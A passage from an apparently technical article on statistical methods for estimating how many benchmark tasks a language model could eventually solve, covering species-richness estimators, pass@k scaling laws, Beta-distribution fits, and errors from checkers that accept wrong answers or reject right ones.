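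Other estimators give a single figure for the total, so they need stronger assumptions. The first-order jackknife assumes that the number of solvable tasks still unsolved shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If it is c/N after N runs, the last run reduces it by c/(N(N − 1)) on average. We already have an estimate of that reduction, Q1/N, so c = (N − 1)Q1 and the estimated total is

tasks solved + ((N − 1)/N) × Q1 = 60 + 5.9 = 65.9.

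The assumption fits the invented benchmark fairly well up to 50 runs. It implies about 54 tasks solved after 25 runs, compared with about 55 from the subset method. But this doesn't show that the same curve continues beyond 50 runs. The second-order jackknife, which adds a 1/N² term and uses Q2, gives an estimate of 67.9 solvable tasks.

A simpler approach divides the number of species seen by the sample coverage. For the invented benchmark, with sample coverage between 98% and 99.7%, this gives only 60.2 to 61.2 tasks. The method assumes that the share of probability seen equals the share of species seen, which is true only if all species are equally common. They aren't on a benchmark, where easy tasks account for nearly all the successes.

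The incidence-based coverage estimator, or ICE, reduces this problem by setting the easy tasks aside. Here 17 tasks were solved between one and five times, with 41 successes between them. The sample coverage for these tasks is 1 − 6/41, or 85%, so ICE raises the 17 to 19.9. Adding the 43 easier tasks gives 62.9, and a further correction for unequal difficulty brings the total to about 63.6. (The usual dividing line is ten successes rather than five.)

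| Estimator | Solvable tasks |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved ÷ sample coverage | 60.2 to 61.2 |
| Chao2, bias-corrected | 62.9 |
| ICE | 63.6 |
| Chao2 | 64.4 |
| First-order jackknife | 65.9 |
| Second-order jackknife | 67.9 |

These figures are fairly close, but that isn't independent confirmation, since they all rest on the same few success counts.

### Tests on reachable code

These estimators can be checked in software testing, where Liyanage and colleagues used seven of them to estimate how many basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) a fuzzer could ever reach in a program.

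They began with five small programs of 63 to 228 blocks, where the fuzzer stopped finding new blocks before a million inputs. Early estimates were too low, and on two programs, where the fuzzer then got stuck, they stayed too low until it had generated ten or a hundred times as many inputs. Closer to the end, most estimators gave values that were too high, but by no more than 15% on average. The two jackknives did best, and a refinement of Chao2 that also uses species seen three and four times did worst.

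Real programs were much harder. On 31 of 32 widely used programs, a week of fuzzing showed no sign of levelling off when plotted against the logarithm of time. Liyanage and colleagues also tested each of six programs 30 times, for a week each time. The table compares the average estimates after one day with what the fuzzer later reached.

| Program | Blocks reached in a day | First-order jackknife | Chao2 | Blocks reached in a week |
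|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,871 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

The fuzzer passed the jackknife's estimated total on all six programs and Chao2's on five. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks". Chao2's aren't really errors, since a lower bound should be below the total. But using these estimates to decide that fuzzing was finished on gif2png or jsoncpp would have been a mistake.

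Chao2 can also be far too high. After 15 minutes of fuzzing jasper, it estimated a total of 11,213 blocks. After a week, the fuzzer had reached 4,584 blocks and the estimate had fallen to 4,585.

The estimates may have been poor because the fuzzer adapts as it learns, unlike independent attempts at a benchmark. To remove this effect, Liyanage and colleagues simulated a fuzzer that reached each block with a fixed probability, based on how often the real one had reached it. Early estimates were still poor, so adaptation can't be the whole explanation. Later estimates came within 3% of the true total, typically once the simulated fuzzer had generated 1% to 10% of the inputs it needed to reach every block.

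That accuracy is hard to rely on in practice, because a tester who doesn't know the total can't tell whether the test has reached this stage. The simulation also left out every block that the real fuzzer hadn't reached in a week, and those blocks are the most likely to make an estimate too low.

In 2018, Böhme considered the objection that a program might contain a branch with an almost infinitesimal chance of running, and replied that typical programs don't have such branches. The later results, which he helped produce, make that reply hard to accept for large programs.

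A recently proposed rule is meant to give an upper limit from the same counts. Under this rule, at most Q1 species remain unseen once Q1 has fallen to the level of Q2. The rule holds if all species are equally common, because the number unseen is then about half of Q1, but it fails if enough species have one-in-a-million probabilities. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, accept that such exceptions are possible and plan to test whether the rule works in practice.

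Choosing a more realistic distribution may not help either. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026) compares six distributions on seven programs. The distribution that best fitted the discoveries estimated totals no more accurately than methods that assume no particular distribution.

### Counting the meanings and sources in model output

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also apply these estimators to language model answers in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They sample ten answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and treat each meaning as a species. They then estimate the "semantic alphabet size", which is the number of meanings the model could produce. A large alphabet means the model is probably unsure, so its answer may be wrong.

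Each answer has one meaning, so this is Good's original setting, and McCabe and colleagues divide the number of meanings seen by the estimated sample coverage. If ten answers have four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8 = 5. When all ten answers differ in meaning, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so they use a measure of how similar the answers are instead. They use the larger of the two figures in other cases.

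Nobody knows the true number of meanings, so the accuracy test used entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and treated an estimate from 100 answers as the correct value. On a set of biomedical questions, adjusting for unseen meanings cut the mean squared error of the ten-answer estimate by more than half for all five models. The estimated number of meanings, or alphabet size, was also among the best of the methods tested for spotting wrong answers. It can be useful for this even if it is too low, as long as it tends to be higher for questions the model gets wrong.

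In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) counts the companies and websites a model returns when asked the same question repeatedly. He runs a company that sells such audits. He uses the Chao2 estimator because a single answer can contain several companies and websites. In one set of 24 repeated queries, the model returned 97 websites, 41 of them only once, and Chao2 estimated a total of 164. In another set, it returned 48 websites and the estimate was 67.

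Żatuchin treats these figures as lower bounds and shows that they can easily suggest a list is complete. He asked Sonar, a model with web search, 50 questions about what to buy, 15 times each. For the typical question, the number of companies found equalled the Chao2 estimate. Yet on 32 of the 50 questions, at least one company had appeared only once. On 12 of those, exactly one company had appeared once and none had appeared twice, so the formula for Q2 = 0 added nothing to the number found.

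The result also depends on what counts as a sighting. Counting every website that Sonar returned gave a typical total of 21 per question, and 22 of the 50 questions had a website that appeared only once. Counting only the websites cited in the answer lowered the typical total to 13, but 39 questions then had a website that was cited only once. The stricter rule made the search look less complete because a website that Sonar returned every time might be cited only once.

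## Extrapolating the solved fraction from the spread of task difficulty

The usual assumptions behind long-range forecasts come from efforts to explain a regularity that researchers noticed in 2024.

### A surprisingly regular curve

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that the solved fraction kept rising smoothly over four orders of magnitude.

| Model and benchmark | Solved with fewer attempts | Solved with more attempts |
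|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |

They described most of these curves with the formula

solved fraction ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each curve. Taking logarithms gives −log(solved fraction) ≈ −a × k^b. This is a power law, which means that multiplying k by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same number. When the solved fraction is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the unsolved share.

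The share of MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct left unsolved fell from 17.1% after 100 attempts to 1.6% after 10,000, a factor of about 3.3 for each tenfold increase in attempts. But the test used only 128 problems, so 1.6% is two problems, and the curve near 10,000 attempts depends on them alone.

The formula didn't fit every case, and Brown and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems, as a poor fit. The Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests in 10,000 attempts, and the formula can't describe a curve that stays at zero. Because b is negative, exp(a × k^b) approaches 1 as k grows, so fitting the formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every task.

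### Why the average improves more slowly than each task

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is odd here because the chance that a single task stays unsolved falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^k after k attempts. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Each of the 128 MATH problems and 159 harmful requests they checked followed the exponential, but for most models the average over tasks followed a power law.

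The unsolved share falls as a power law because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. A few dozen attempts solve nearly all of the easiest half, a few hundred solve most of the next quarter, and a few thousand solve most of the next eighth. The unsolved share of each group falls exponentially, but the unsolved share of all tasks halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with exponent log10(2), or 0.30.

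Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that close to p = 0, the density of success probabilities is approximately C × p^(b − 1), where b is now a positive number. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) and only small values of p matter, so

unsolved share ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b − 1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this shape. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero and the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/k. Smaller values of b mean that more tasks crowd towards zero and progress is slower.

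The theorem assumes an endless supply of tasks, but a benchmark is finite and so has a hardest solvable task. Once k is well above 1/p for that task, the remaining failures disappear exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain an exception in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. For most models the curve followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it improved faster than any power law. That model answered every request within the sampling budget, so no tail of very hard requests slowed the improvement. If some tasks are impossible, the unsolved share instead levels off above zero.

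### The Beta model

Forecasting requires a whole distribution of success probabilities, not just its shape near zero. The most common choice is the Beta distribution, which appeared earlier as a prior for a single task. Here it describes how p varies across the benchmark. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), so near zero it has the shape in the theorem, with b = α.

Let B(α, β) be the integral of p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) from 0 to 1. To find the unsolved share after k attempts, we average (1 − p)^k over the distribution. This adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so

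pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

The ratio is a product of k simple factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that another attempt fails on a task that has failed every attempt so far. The factors get closer to 1 because a task with a long record of failures is probably a hard one. For large k, the product is close to

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α).

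For the invented benchmark, α = 0.15 and β = 0.385 reproduce the success counts well.

| Runs in which the model solved the task | Observed tasks | Expected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 6 or more | 43 | 44.0 |

The unsolved share is then about 0.72 × k^(−0.15), which gives these forecasts.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
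|---|---|
| 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 500 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 |
| No limit | 100 |

Halving the number of unsolved tasks takes about 100 times as many attempts. For 25 more runs, the fitted model predicts 2.4 newly solved tasks, almost the same as the Good–Toulmin forecast of 2.3. It can also forecast much further ahead than Good–Toulmin, but only because we assumed the shape of the distribution. Even if that shape is right, α is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.22, which puts the forecast for 500 attempts between 69 and 76 tasks.

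The limit of 100 tasks in the table's last row follows from the choice of a Beta distribution, not from the data. A Beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast must eventually reach 100 tasks, even if the 40 unsolved tasks are all impossible. Under the fit, solving 99 tasks would take over two trillion attempts per task.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already used a Beta distribution to explain the curves that Brown and colleagues published. He applied it to failure probabilities, so his α is β here, and his β is α. In the notation used here, he found α of around 0.35, so halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts. He also multiplied the curve by a ceiling, since a real model might never solve everything. Setting the ceiling to 0.8 means assuming that 20% of tasks are impossible.

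Levi then fitted the same curves with a model that has no spread in difficulty. Every task has the same failure probability, but attempts are correlated, so k attempts are equivalent to fewer than k independent ones. At one setting of the correlation, 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones. Brown and colleagues drew their attempts independently, so correlation can't be what produced their curves. But the model still fitted well for large k, so a good fit to the average curve is weak evidence of what produced it.

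### Problems with fitting a line

The simplest way to extrapolate is to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, plot the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line fitted to them. Besides objecting to the regression itself, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the true curve may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at large k.

Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at the start and the second later. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.09% of tasks will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 4%. The early attempts mostly show how quickly the model solves the easy tasks, so they provide little information about the hard ones.

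Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of success probabilities and calculate the curve from it, instead of fitting a line. They sort tasks into bins by observed success rate and choose the distribution whose probability in each bin best matches the number of tasks there. Tasks with no successes go in the lowest bin, since we know only that their success rates are too low to measure. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the regression's. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

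Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found a weakness in this too. Binning treats the observed rate as if it were the true one, so it confuses moderately hard tasks that were unlucky with very hard ones. They instead use the probability of the actual counts. If a task has s successes in n attempts, its probability under the Beta model is

C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s)/B(α, β).

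This is the beta-binomial distribution. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for all the tasks, and the fitted α and β maximise it. The expected counts in the table for the invented benchmark come from the beta-binomial formula.

### Spending attempts on the hardest tasks

The likelihood also allows the number of attempts to differ between tasks. Kazdan and colleagues use this to direct each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. A solved task therefore gets no more attempts while any other task remains unsolved.

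On the invented benchmark, if the fitted Beta model is right, this would allow about 120 attempts at each unsolved task instead of 50, with the same total of 5,000. The language model would solve about 65 tasks instead of 60, and the zero-success bound on each remaining task would fall from 5.8% to about 2.5%.

Early stopping like this makes Q1 and Q2 unusable for the Good–Toulmin and Chao estimates, but the Beta fit remains valid. The choice of the next task depends only on results already seen, so it doesn't affect which values of α and β make the data most likely. The fit is now based on how many samples each first success took.

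To justify the method, Kazdan and colleagues work out how to divide the attempts if we already knew every p and used a plug-in estimate of pass@k. A task should then get attempts in proportion to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

For k = 1,000 this practically rules out easy tasks, as they say. But the expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 here, and falls to zero at p = 0, so with perfect knowledge we'd make no attempts at impossible tasks. Under their rule, nearly all attempts can end up going to those tasks.

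Failed attempts on unsolved tasks aren't necessarily wasted, because a fitted distribution needs them to tell impossible tasks from hard ones. In one simulation, half of 100 tasks had p = 0.3 and the rest were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. With attempts spread evenly, the Beta fit overestimated this because the impossible tasks looked merely hard. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks brought the estimate to the correct value much faster.

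Another simulation compares both ways of fitting and both ways of dividing attempts. It uses 64 tasks with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The table gives the root mean squared error of the pass@1,000 forecasts.

| Method of fitting | Attempts spread evenly | Attempts on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

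The test behind these figures favors the beta-binomial method. A uniform distribution is itself a Beta distribution, with α = β = 1, so the family that the method fits was certain to contain the right answer. The benefit of concentrating attempts also depends on the benchmark. It is greatest when a few tasks are much harder than the rest, and small when nearly all the tasks are hard, because there are then few easy tasks whose attempts can be reassigned.

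### Tests against 10,000 attempts per task

The more convincing tests use real models. Kazdan and colleagues took published results for problems from MATH and Code Contests and for harmful requests from AdvBench, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They gave each method between about one and a hundred attempts per task and compared its forecasts with the full results.

The beta-binomial method with concentrated attempts was the most accurate across the models and data sets. On some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The binned fit consistently predicted too low a solved fraction at large k. The regression was the least accurate, and often predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

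That last failure arises because the regression in these tests models pass@k itself as a power law, C × k^(−a), where a is negative, so its predictions grow without limit. It doesn't apply to the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted, exp(a × k^b), which can't exceed 1. The tests therefore show that the beta-binomial method beats a poor extrapolation, but they don't show how much it improves on Brown and colleagues' formula.

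It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the better fit and how much from the choice of tasks to attempt. Kazdan and colleagues say they couldn't easily separate the two on the real data, so they turned to simulations.

With 10,000 attempts per task, they can't measure success probabilities below about 0.0001, so their tests can't show whether forecasts are right for harder tasks. They also note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. They prove that as attempts accumulate, the fit converges to the Beta distribution that best describes the tasks, but acknowledge that this distribution may still give the wrong pass@k.

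### Mixtures of Betas

A single Beta distribution has only two parameters, so it may not fit a benchmark that combines routine exercises with research problems. Tironi and colleagues therefore allow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. The forecast is the average of the separate Betas' forecasts, weighted by w1, w2 and so on, which add up to 1.

The test covered 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. The table shows the average error in pass@60 for the mixture and for the plug-in estimate.

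| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Attempts used per task | Plug-in error | Mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 20 models | 30 | 5 | 12.3 points | 4.6 points |
| | | 40 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Five other competitions, 4 models | 30–53 | 5 | 8.8 points | 3.8 points |
| | | 40 | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| SuperGPQA, 4 models | 3,600 | 5 | 17.9 points | 1.6 points |
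| | | 40 | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |

An error of four or five points is good for five attempts per task. But the plug-in estimate is a weak baseline, since it is known to be too low on average. The test also stops at 80 attempts, and most tasks that matter at k = 60 have success probabilities above 1%, so the results are little evidence of how accurate forecasts for thousands of attempts would be.

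Tironi and colleagues choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a component only if the fit improves by enough to justify the extra parameters. BIC selected a single Beta in 95% of fits, but this is weak evidence for the simple model because most of the benchmarks had only about 30 tasks. An extra component adds three parameters, and with 30 tasks it has to make the data about 165 times as likely for BIC to select it. On SuperGPQA, which has 3,600 questions, BIC selected a single Beta in only 43% of fits. When there were at least 35 attempts per question, three-quarters of the SuperGPQA fits had two or more components.

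Tironi and colleagues calculate their error bars as if the chosen number of components were known, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty about the shape of the distribution. At large k, that may be most of the uncertainty.

### Adding a lump of impossible tasks

A different way to extend the Beta model is to let a share π of the tasks have p = 0 exactly, while the rest follow a Beta distribution. Statisticians call this zero inflation, because it adds tasks that can never produce anything but a zero. The forecast becomes

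pass@k = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)],

and it levels off at 1 − π instead of 1. This is the same formula as Levi's curve with a ceiling, except that we can now fit it to the success counts.

In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared priors of this general kind on CodeContests and two sets of shorter programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. They report that the lump was particularly informative where many tasks had success probabilities at or near zero. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a lump. It is at least worth considering on a benchmark of very hard problems, because leaving it out means assuming that no task is impossible.

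Unfortunately, the success counts say very little about how large the lump is. Under the Beta model, after many runs and with β not too large, there is a simple relationship between the tasks solved once and those that are solvable but still unsolved:

solvable but unsolved ≈ Q1/α.

The invented benchmark has Q1 = 6. If α = 0.15, all 40 unsolved tasks are solvable. If α = 0.3, about 20 are solvable, and if α = 0.6, only about ten are. The number of impossible tasks therefore depends on α, which we must estimate from the rest of the counts.

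The most direct evidence about α is the number of tasks solved twice, because Q2/Q1 is approximately (1 + α)/2. With Q1 = 6, we'd expect 3.5 tasks solved twice if α = 0.15, 3.9 if α = 0.3 and 4.8 if α = 0.6. A difference of about one task therefore separates a benchmark with no impossible tasks from one with 30. This makes the estimate unstable. The observed Q2 of 4 gives α = 0.33 and about 18 solvable unsolved tasks, but a Q2 of 5 would give nine, and a Q2 of 3 would give α = 0 and an infinite number.

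Using all the counts helps only a little. Assuming 20 impossible tasks fits the invented benchmark as well as assuming none. Even with 35 impossible tasks, the best fit makes the data about half as likely, which is far too small a difference to rule out 35.

### Same fit, different forecasts

More tasks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains this with moments, the averages of p, p², p³ and so on across tasks. With n attempts per task, the expected success counts depend only on the first n moments, while pass@k depends on the first k. When k is larger than n, two distributions of p can therefore give the same expected counts but different values of pass@k, however many tasks the benchmark has.

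Fitting a Beta distribution fills in the missing moments by assumption. The same limit applies to mixtures of Betas. Tironi and colleagues point out that five attempts per task can determine at most two components, because a mixture of H Betas has 3H − 1 parameters.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the distributions needn't even agree exactly, because chance variation in the counts hides small differences. The invented benchmark could have come from any of these four:

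- **One Beta:** α = 0.15 and β = 0.385, with no impossible tasks.
- **20 impossible:** the other 80 tasks follow a Beta with α = 0.3 and β = 0.785.
- **30 impossible:** the other 70 tasks follow a Beta with α = 0.5 and β = 1.26.
- **30 very hard:** the same as "30 impossible", except that those 30 tasks have p = 0.0005 instead of zero.

The next table compares the expected success counts after 50 runs with the observed ones.

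| | Unsolved | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 40 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| One Beta | 40.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 44.0 |
| 20 impossible | 40.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 42.3 |
| 30 impossible | 40.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 43.2 |
| 30 very hard | 39.3 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 43.2 |

The likelihoods of all four differ by less than 20%, so no test could distinguish between them using these data. Their forecasts of the number of tasks solved differ more.

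| | 75 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Beta | 62 | 72 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 impossible | 62 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| 30 impossible | 62 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| 30 very hard | 63 | 73 | 97 | 100 |

The choice of distribution hardly affects the forecast at 75 attempts, but it changes the forecast by about six tasks at 500 attempts and by 28 at 5,000. At 5,000 attempts, the single Beta's forecast falls between those of two other distributions that fit equally well, 11 tasks above one and 17 below the other.

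The single Beta would have the best BIC here because it has the fewest parameters. Choosing it is a reasonable way to avoid overfitting the counts, but its better BIC is no reason to think that the model will solve 80 tasks in 5,000 attempts. A tester who needs a long-range forecast should fit several distributions and report how far their forecasts differ, because the interval from any single fit will be too narrow.

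Information about the tasks can narrow the range. For example, if experts have solved all 40 of the unsolved tasks with the same tools, it is less plausible that 30 of them are impossible for the model, though the model may still be unable to do what the experts did. Without such information, the tester has to make many more attempts. Even if the distribution were known exactly, the number of tasks solved after 500 attempts per task would vary by chance by two or three in either direction, so a result of 70 would be compatible with all four distributions. Making 5,000 attempts per task would distinguish most of the distributions, but would take up to 198,000 further attempts on the 40 unsolved tasks.

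## Checker errors, lucky guesses, dependent attempts and changed sampling settings

Thousands of further attempts can separate very hard tasks from impossible ones only if the checker marks those attempts correctly. Every formula so far assumes that it does, and that attempts at a task are independent and share one success probability p. None of these assumptions holds perfectly on a real benchmark, and the resulting errors do the most harm on rarely solved tasks, which the estimates depend on most.

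### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of incorrect attempts. A task that the model can never solve then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of appearing solved after 1,000 attempts. The same error rate hardly matters on easy tasks, because correct attempts far outnumber wrongly accepted ones.

| True success probability | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
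| 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

Over 50 runs, an impossible task that gets any false successes nearly always gets just one, so these errors inflate Q1. Suppose the model genuinely solved only 58 tasks in the invented benchmark. We would expect this checker to give two of the other 42 tasks one false success each, which would raise Q1 from 4 to 6 and leave Q2 unchanged. The discovery rate would then rise from 0.08 to 0.12 new tasks per run, and Chao2's estimate of further solvable tasks from 2.0 to 4.4.

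More runs don't fix this. If 30 tasks are impossible, then after 1,000 runs we would expect about 11 of them to have no successes, 11 to have one and 5.5 to have two. From those counts, Chao2 estimates that 11 more tasks are solvable. Chao2 estimates how many tasks the checker could ever mark as solved, whether or not the answers are right. The formula is working properly in this case, because the checker would eventually accept an answer to all 30.

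*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of checker errors using HumanEval, the 164 Python problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. The study used the original unit tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. As a result, some models could never match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

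The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. The model solves the easy tasks early, so the programs accepted later come mostly from hard ones, even though later attempts at any given task are no worse than the first. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computation were free.

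### How often tests accept wrong code

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The 30 highest-ranked coding agents had produced 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text.

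The 20% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, but the formulas need the chance that the checker accepts a wrong patch. The counts allow a rough estimate. Thirty agents and 500 tasks make 15,000 results, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, there were 6,143 wrong patches in total, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, or 36%. At that rate, an agent that could never fix a bug would probably appear to have fixed it within two attempts.

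Rejection rates varied widely around that average, and the new tests rejected no patches on 249 of the 500 tasks. On 53 tasks, Yu and colleagues found that some new tests wrongly required details specific to the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. Leaving out all 53 tasks lowers the share of patches rejected from 20% to 15%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such audits, points out that 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks with faulty new tests and doesn't measure how many valid patches the new tests reject.

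Other estimates are lower. Tests from *UTBoost* (2025) rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches, and those in *Probe to Generate* (2026) cut the scores of ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Shorter programs are easier to test thoroughly. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found four wrong patches among 216 that had passed, and cites a rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

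Even experts sometimes can't tell whether a patch is wrong. According to the review, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) audited 877 accepted patches and used automated tests to flag 260 that behaved differently from the reference solution. The researchers inspected 77 of these, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51.

A proof checker such as Lean avoids nearly all of these errors, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

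### Lucky guesses

A checker that tests only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a 1 − 0.999^1,024 ≈ 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. With only 30 possible answers, as in the probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, 21 random guesses give a better than even chance.

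Real guesses aren't uniform. A model probably guesses 12 more often than 587, so the guessing rate differs from task to task.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to competition problems whose final answers were correct. Flawed solutions were more common on harder benchmarks, and making more attempts didn't eliminate them. They inflated pass@N more than the accuracy of selection by a reward model, and counting them as wrong removed much of pass@N's apparent advantage.

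Wang and colleagues tested models that don't write long chains of reasoning, so the rates may be different now. They also counted a missing step as a flaw, but a model that skips a step may still have understood the problem.

### Removing false successes

The simplest remedy is to read the rare successes. In the invented benchmark, the model solved six tasks once and four tasks twice, which leaves only 14 answers to read. Those answers largely determine both the discovery rate and the Chao2 estimate. A person should probably read them, or at least check a model's reading, because GPT-4o and the open models that Wang and colleagues tried were poor at spotting flawed reasoning.

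A tester can also subtract a guessing rate. If the checker accepts an attempt with probability g when the model hasn't really solved the task, the chance that an attempt fails is (1 − p)(1 − g). When g is the same for every task, averaging over the benchmark gives

corrected pass@k = 1 − (1 − observed pass@k)/(1 − g)^k.

With g = 0.001, the correction lowers the invented benchmark's solved fraction after 50 runs from 0.60 to 1 − 0.40/0.951 = 0.58. This implies that about two of the 60 tasks counted as solved are false successes, but it doesn't identify them. The correction also magnifies any error in the observed fraction, by a factor of 2.7 at k = 1,000 and about 150 at k = 5,000. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can get a rough value for g from the number of options. For a program checker, the tester can estimate g by submitting plausible programs known to be wrong.

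A stricter rule requires repeated success, as Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ does. With g = 0.001, an impossible task has a 4.9% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts but only a 0.1% chance of two or more. The rule also excludes many genuine successes. Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the chance that a task with p = 0.01 counts as solved from 39% to 9%. The required number of successes must also grow with the number of attempts, because after 1,000 attempts an impossible task has a 26% chance of at least two false successes.

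Repetition is no protection against a test that misses a common mistake. In the password example, 25 patches passed with the same error.

### Correct answers that fail

If a checker rejects a share r of correct answers, the success probability falls from p to p(1 − r), and the model needs about 1/(1 − r) times as many attempts, or twice as many when the checker rejects half of the correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues therefore considered false rejections less of a problem than false acceptances. They acknowledged that a checker might reject every correct answer to a task, but thought it unclear whether this happened in practice.

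OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
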